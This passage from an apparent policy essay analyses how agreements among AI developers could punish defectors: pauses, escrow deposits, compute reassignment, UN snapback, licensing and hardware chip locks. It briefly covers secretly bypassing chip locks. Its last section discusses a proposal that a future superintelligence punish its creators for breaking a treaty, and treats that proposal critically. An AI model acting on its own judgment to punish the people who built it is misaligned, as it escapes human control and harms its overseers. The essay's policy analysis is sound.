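A punishment can survive an offer to start over if the punisher gains from carrying it out, or if the parties have given the decision to someone else. Developers could write either feature into a restraint agreement. None of their 2026 pledges includes either, and the closest equivalents are proposals for treaties between governments.

### A pause while the others catch up

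Under penance, the defector holds back while its rival advances, which rewards the punisher. A developer that had broken an agreement would stop training new frontier models until independent evaluators confirmed that the others had caught up. It could keep selling its existing models and doing safety research. The members would have to agree in advance on how to measure the gap, who would measure it, and what work the defector could continue.

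The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, works in a similar way. The firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it. It may slow to the safety threshold's speed while it waits if it is level with the threshold, or pause completely if it is above it. But if its lead is too large or the threshold is too far behind, it keeps racing. With a constant hazard, a leader that is going to wait should do so immediately, because waiting becomes less attractive the longer it races.

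The earlier example, with a hazard of 0.9 and a time unit of one year, shows when a defector would accept such a pause. Suppose one firm races for two weeks before its rival reacts. The rival, which kept to the agreed pace, can then catch up by racing for one week, while the safety threshold takes two weeks to reach the defector's level. The table gives each firm's value per unit of its own profit at that moment.

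| What happens next | Defector | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both race for good | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Both pause for two weeks, and the defector keeps its lead | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| The defector pauses for two weeks, and its rival catches up before pausing too | 0.373 | 0.395 |

The defector accepts the pause because a race would be worse for it. Its rival insists on catching up because it would get less from simply forgiving the breach, so it would reject an offer to start over. The punishment also deters defection, because a breach is worth 0.377 to the defector, including the two weeks of racing alone, compared with 0.400 for keeping the agreement.

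A defector with a bigger lead would refuse because it would have to wait longer, while its rival's progress reduced its profits and its own models remained above the safety threshold. In the example, a defector with a head start of more than about four and a half weeks does better by racing on. For roughly two weeks after that, it would still agree to a pause that let it keep its lead, but later it would refuse even that kind of pause. If one unit of time were ten years, these periods would be ten times as long.

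Fudenberg and Koh's strategy depends only on how capable each firm is, not on who broke the agreement, so nobody needs to prove a breach before the leader waits. But a company that got ahead honestly would also have to wait, which would give developers less reason to do good work within the rules. The closest real-world commitment to this strategy is Anthropic's policy of delaying dangerous development when it clearly leads. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it leads, and it does not have to wait until its rivals catch up.

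An agreement that punishes only firms that cheat avoids this unfairness but tempts firms to accuse innocent rivals. In the two-firm example, the punisher gets 6 from a round of penance instead of the 4 it gets from mutual restraint, so a false finding against its rival would gain it an extra 2. Firms that benefit from a penance should therefore not decide whether a breach occurred.

### Money or computing power held by a third party

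The citric acid cartel required companies that had sold too much to buy from the others afterwards, but this worked only if the offending company was willing to pay. A deposit removes that problem because the company pays before it has done anything wrong. Each member would place money with a bank or another neutral holder, which would pay it out if a named evaluator found a breach and otherwise return it when the agreement ended.

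Suppose a company would gain 100 by cheating, the chance of detection is 0.5, and the company keeps its gain even if the evaluator catches it. A deposit of D deters it if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

0.5 × D ≥ 100, or D ≥ 200.

If detection also takes away the gain, for example because evaluators stop a training run before it finishes, the company gains 100 only half the time. The expected gain is then 50, and a deposit of 100 is enough. If the probability of detection rises to 0.9, even a company that keeps its gain needs to deposit only 111.

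The deposit must be larger if the evaluator sometimes finds a breach where there was none. Suppose this happens 10 percent of the time when the company has complied. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the deposit has to be 100 / 0.4 = 250. An honest company would expect to lose 25 of this and might reasonably refuse to sign.

A deposit of the right size deters defection even if the other companies immediately forgive the defector and everyone returns to restraint, because the defector still loses the money. The agreement also has to specify who receives the deposit. If the loyal members receive it, they have no reason to cancel the penalty, since they would give up the money. But they would also profit from false findings of defection, and the defector may demand some of the money back in exchange for not racing. In the two-firm example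 with a discount factor of 0.5, the loyal firm gains 6 when restraint replaces a race, so it would return up to 6 to restore restraint.

Sending the money to a public fund would remove the reward for false accusations, but the loyal members would then lose nothing by forgiving the defector. Whoever holds the money would therefore need instructions that the members could not change, even unanimously.

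The size of the deposit is the biggest obstacle. If Anthropic deposited all of the $93.5 billion it raised in its initial public offering and a breach had a 50 percent chance of detection, the deposit would deter only breaches worth less than about $47 billion. Winning the AI race outright would probably be worth far more. A deposit could still deter smaller breaches, such as skipping an agreed safety test to release a product a month early.

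Companies could instead deposit control over some of their AI chips with a neutral data center operator. A developer would keep using its chips, but the operator could reassign them if the developer was found in breach. Suppose two developers have equal computing power and the defector loses half of its chips to its rival. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's calibration, the defector slows down by 29 percent and its rival speeds up by 22 percent. The rival then works 1.7 times as fast as the defector and can catch up even if the defector refuses to pause. But speeding up also makes the rival's own models more dangerous. Assigning the chips to safety research would slow the defector without speeding up the rival.

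A defector could also compensate its rivals by letting them use the model it built in violation of the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a similar arrangement between states, in which a leading state shares its AI with states that have fallen behind. Specially designed chips would let the recipients run the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the state that shared it could not take it back. Sharing the model would reduce the defector's advantage much faster than a pause would, but it would spread a model the agreement was supposed to prevent.

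Whatever the members deposit, they must agree in advance on the holder, the evaluator and the definition of a breach. The White House accord does not specify how to establish a breach, so a holder would have no finding to act on. US developers would also need legal advice before setting up a joint system of fines, because the Supreme Court counted such a system against the dressmakers' guild in 1941.

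### Penalties that return unless someone stops them

The United Nations used an automatic trigger, called *snapback*, to enforce the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. New UN sanctions normally need nine votes in the fifteen-member Security Council and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under those rules, Russia or China could have protected Iran after a breach by vetoing new sanctions.

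The deal's designers made the return of sanctions the default response to a reported violation. Mishra (2025) explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that under Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. A veto could therefore block continued relief, but it could no longer block the return of sanctions.

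France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent this notice on 28 August 2025. In the vote on 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief, while nine members opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, as Reuters' *UN reinstates arms embargo, other sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

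According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the European governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to international inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The governments said Iran had not engaged seriously, while Iran's foreign minister said it had made workable proposals. The trigger allowed renegotiation but ensured that failed talks led to punishment instead of continued relief.

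Making punishment the default can make it much more likely in a group that finds it hard to agree. Suppose an AI agreement has four loyal members, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of preferring to forgive a defector. If all four must vote for a punishment, it happens 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, of the time. If the punishment is automatic unless all four vote to cancel it, it happens 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, of the time. The members can still cancel it if they all prefer to forgive, unless the agreement also requires the consent of someone outside the group, such as an evaluator or a government.

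Another weakness in the Iranian case is that someone still has to start the process. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, but the three governments did not send their notice until six years later. An AI agreement could avoid such a delay by having an evaluator's finding start the process.

The parties may also disagree about who broke the deal. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the required dispute procedure and violated their own obligations. China blamed the United States, which had withdrawn from the deal in 2018. AI developers could have the same argument if several breached their agreement in different ways.

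Finally, snapback restored the sanctions automatically but not their monitoring. The Council was supposed to revive a panel of experts to report on violations, but its members had to agree unanimously on whom to appoint, and for a year they could not. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, although eleven members voted for it. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council no longer had any basis for discussing the matter. Iran also moved to suspend a recent cooperation agreement with the inspectors. AI developers that copied snapback would therefore need to appoint and pay the people who monitor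 a penalty before anyone incurs it.

They would also need a much shorter timetable. In the penance example, a 30-day procedure would use up nearly all the time in which the defector would still agree to wait, even if it began on the day of the breach.

A defector might escape an automatic penalty by leaving the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI treaty. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so the remaining members could prepare for a competitor building one. Even with a notice period, a state may leave on disputed terms, as North Korea did when it quit the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement should therefore state that a penalty for an earlier breach still applies after a member gives notice.

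### Courts, licenses and suppliers

Outsiders can enforce a punishment after the parties no longer want it, but only if they don't need the parties' cooperation. Private lawsuits do need it. If developers signed an ordinary contract that set damages for a breach, the company that sued could drop the case in exchange for a new deal. US courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law and contract terms that punish rather than compensate.

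A punishment imposed by a licensing authority would be harder to renegotiate, because companies that had settled their dispute could not restore a license the government had withdrawn. Several proposals would give governments such power over computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking computing licenses, restricting trade, or having chips shut themselves down when a developer exceeds a limit.

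Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and required approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition could respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of a prohibited project. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

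Losing permission to train would be harder for a rich company to ignore than the fines in current state laws. But a government can't stop anyone from using chips unless it knows where they are. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a plan in which governments would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory.

Cloud companies could act sooner by each writing into its contracts that a customer loses access if an evaluator finds a breach. A supplier with other customers waiting for chips and no stake in the defector would lose little by enforcing this clause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers can move to suppliers in countries with looser rules, and that a developer with its own data centers is out of reach. Suppliers would also have to adopt the clause separately, or under a government order,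 to avoid a boycott claim.

### Holding the keys to each other's chips

The most powerful proposals would let treaty members stop one another's computing directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a mechanism that could be added to AI chips to enforce agreed rules. For example, a chip might run only while it had a current digital license signed by a participating government. The other governments could then stop a defector by refusing to renew its licenses.

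Such a halt would be a penance the defector could not refuse, however large its lead. Aarne and Petrie consider a version in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing. They expect states to use this power mainly as a bargaining tool. States that are behind could use it to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

The mechanism's usefulness as a punishment depends on who must sign the licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of those states refused, which protects against abuse. But a defector among them could license its own chips. If every state had to sign, any one of them could blackmail the rest. To punish a member, the states would need a rule between these extremes, such as a majority vote that excludes the accused.

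Chips can also have a built-in version of snapback. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chips lock unless the participating states approve a new set. But if one state secretly found a way to bypass the locks on its own chips, it could refuse to approve any update and shut down everyone else's computing while its own continued. A possible solution is to let some of the states, such as a majority, extend the old rules when the whole group cannot agree.

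Locks can also hinder retaliation. If a defector breaks the locks on its chips, the other states may remain bound by theirs while the defector builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on monitoring alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected a breach. They make an exception for cases where even a short breach could be decisive, since the others might not have time to respond.

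Aarne and Petrie also estimate when two rival blocs would stay in an agreement. They find that even a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in, if each bloc values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power and the first to defect has a 75 percent chance of winning. If the balance of power is worth 1, and losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is slightly more than staying in. The agreement therefore holds only if the blocs regard catastrophe as worse than losing. If the risk is 20 percent, defecting is worth 0.9, and the agreement holds without this assumption.

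No country can use such a system yet. Researchers have proposed chips that can be disabled only if several governments agree, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has designed this in detail. New chips take years to develop and even longer to replace the old ones, and until then a defector could use unlocked chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that countries may not trust an off switch if they suspect each other of running secret projects. Finke assumes that without shared control over chips, major powers would keep an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations. If states care as little about their reputations as polluting companies have, they may not keep the treaty for long.

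### Leaving the punishment to a future AI

David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI risk, proposed in October 2026 that a superintelligent AI could itself punish the people who broke a treaty to build it. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) called for a broad public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking an AI treaty should lose more than they gained. The AI would learn of this agreement, probably from its training data. If it shared ordinary human values, it would understand that its creators had acted treacherously and could punish them or refuse to reward them.

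The penalty would have to exceed the gain because punishment is uncertain. Suppose a defector gains 100 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a future AI will punish it. If the punishment is only to take back the 100, the defector still expects to keep 90 on average. The penalty would have to be at least 1,000, or ten times the gain, to eliminate the expected profit.

The proposal needs much less agreement than a treaty, because a defector would have to worry about how its own AI might react even if some companies and governments had not endorsed the principle. A defector also cannot negotiate with a punisher that does not exist yet. But the defector would train the AI, and could try to make it loyal to its owner or remove the agreement from its training data. Manheim thinks removing the agreement would be nearly impossible if it were famous enough. He also argues that building an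 AI that ignored widely shared norms would be self-defeating, since nobody could trust it.

This argument is weakest against a reckless developer. A company confident that it can control its AI will not expect the AI to turn against it, and a company that did expect this would have a strong reason to make the AI more obedient. Even careful developers might object, because an AI that decides by itself to punish people is hard to reconcile with human control.

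A well-behaved AI might not carry out the punishment either. By the time it could act, the breach would be over, and punishing its creators would deter nobody unless others might still defect. To punish them anyway, the AI would have to value carrying out the threat as an end in itself. If it followed whatever principles people broadly endorsed, the public could endorse an amnesty, especially if the new AI had made many people richer. The offer to start over would then come from the public instead of the defector's rivals.

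Others doubt that a superintelligent AI would care about treachery. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake. The argument concerns bargains between people and AIs, but an AI with no interest in promises would have little reason to punish people for breaking theirs. Manheim answers that creating an AI this badly aligned would be even more foolish. If so, the danger of the AI itself should deter the defector, and the public agreement adds no further deterrence.

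Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and even this seems uncertain. It would most influence developers that already believe their AI will be both powerful and fair-minded. It would hardly affect a company that broke a pacing limit to release a better product a few months early, since the company could spend the profits long before any superintelligence existed to take them back.
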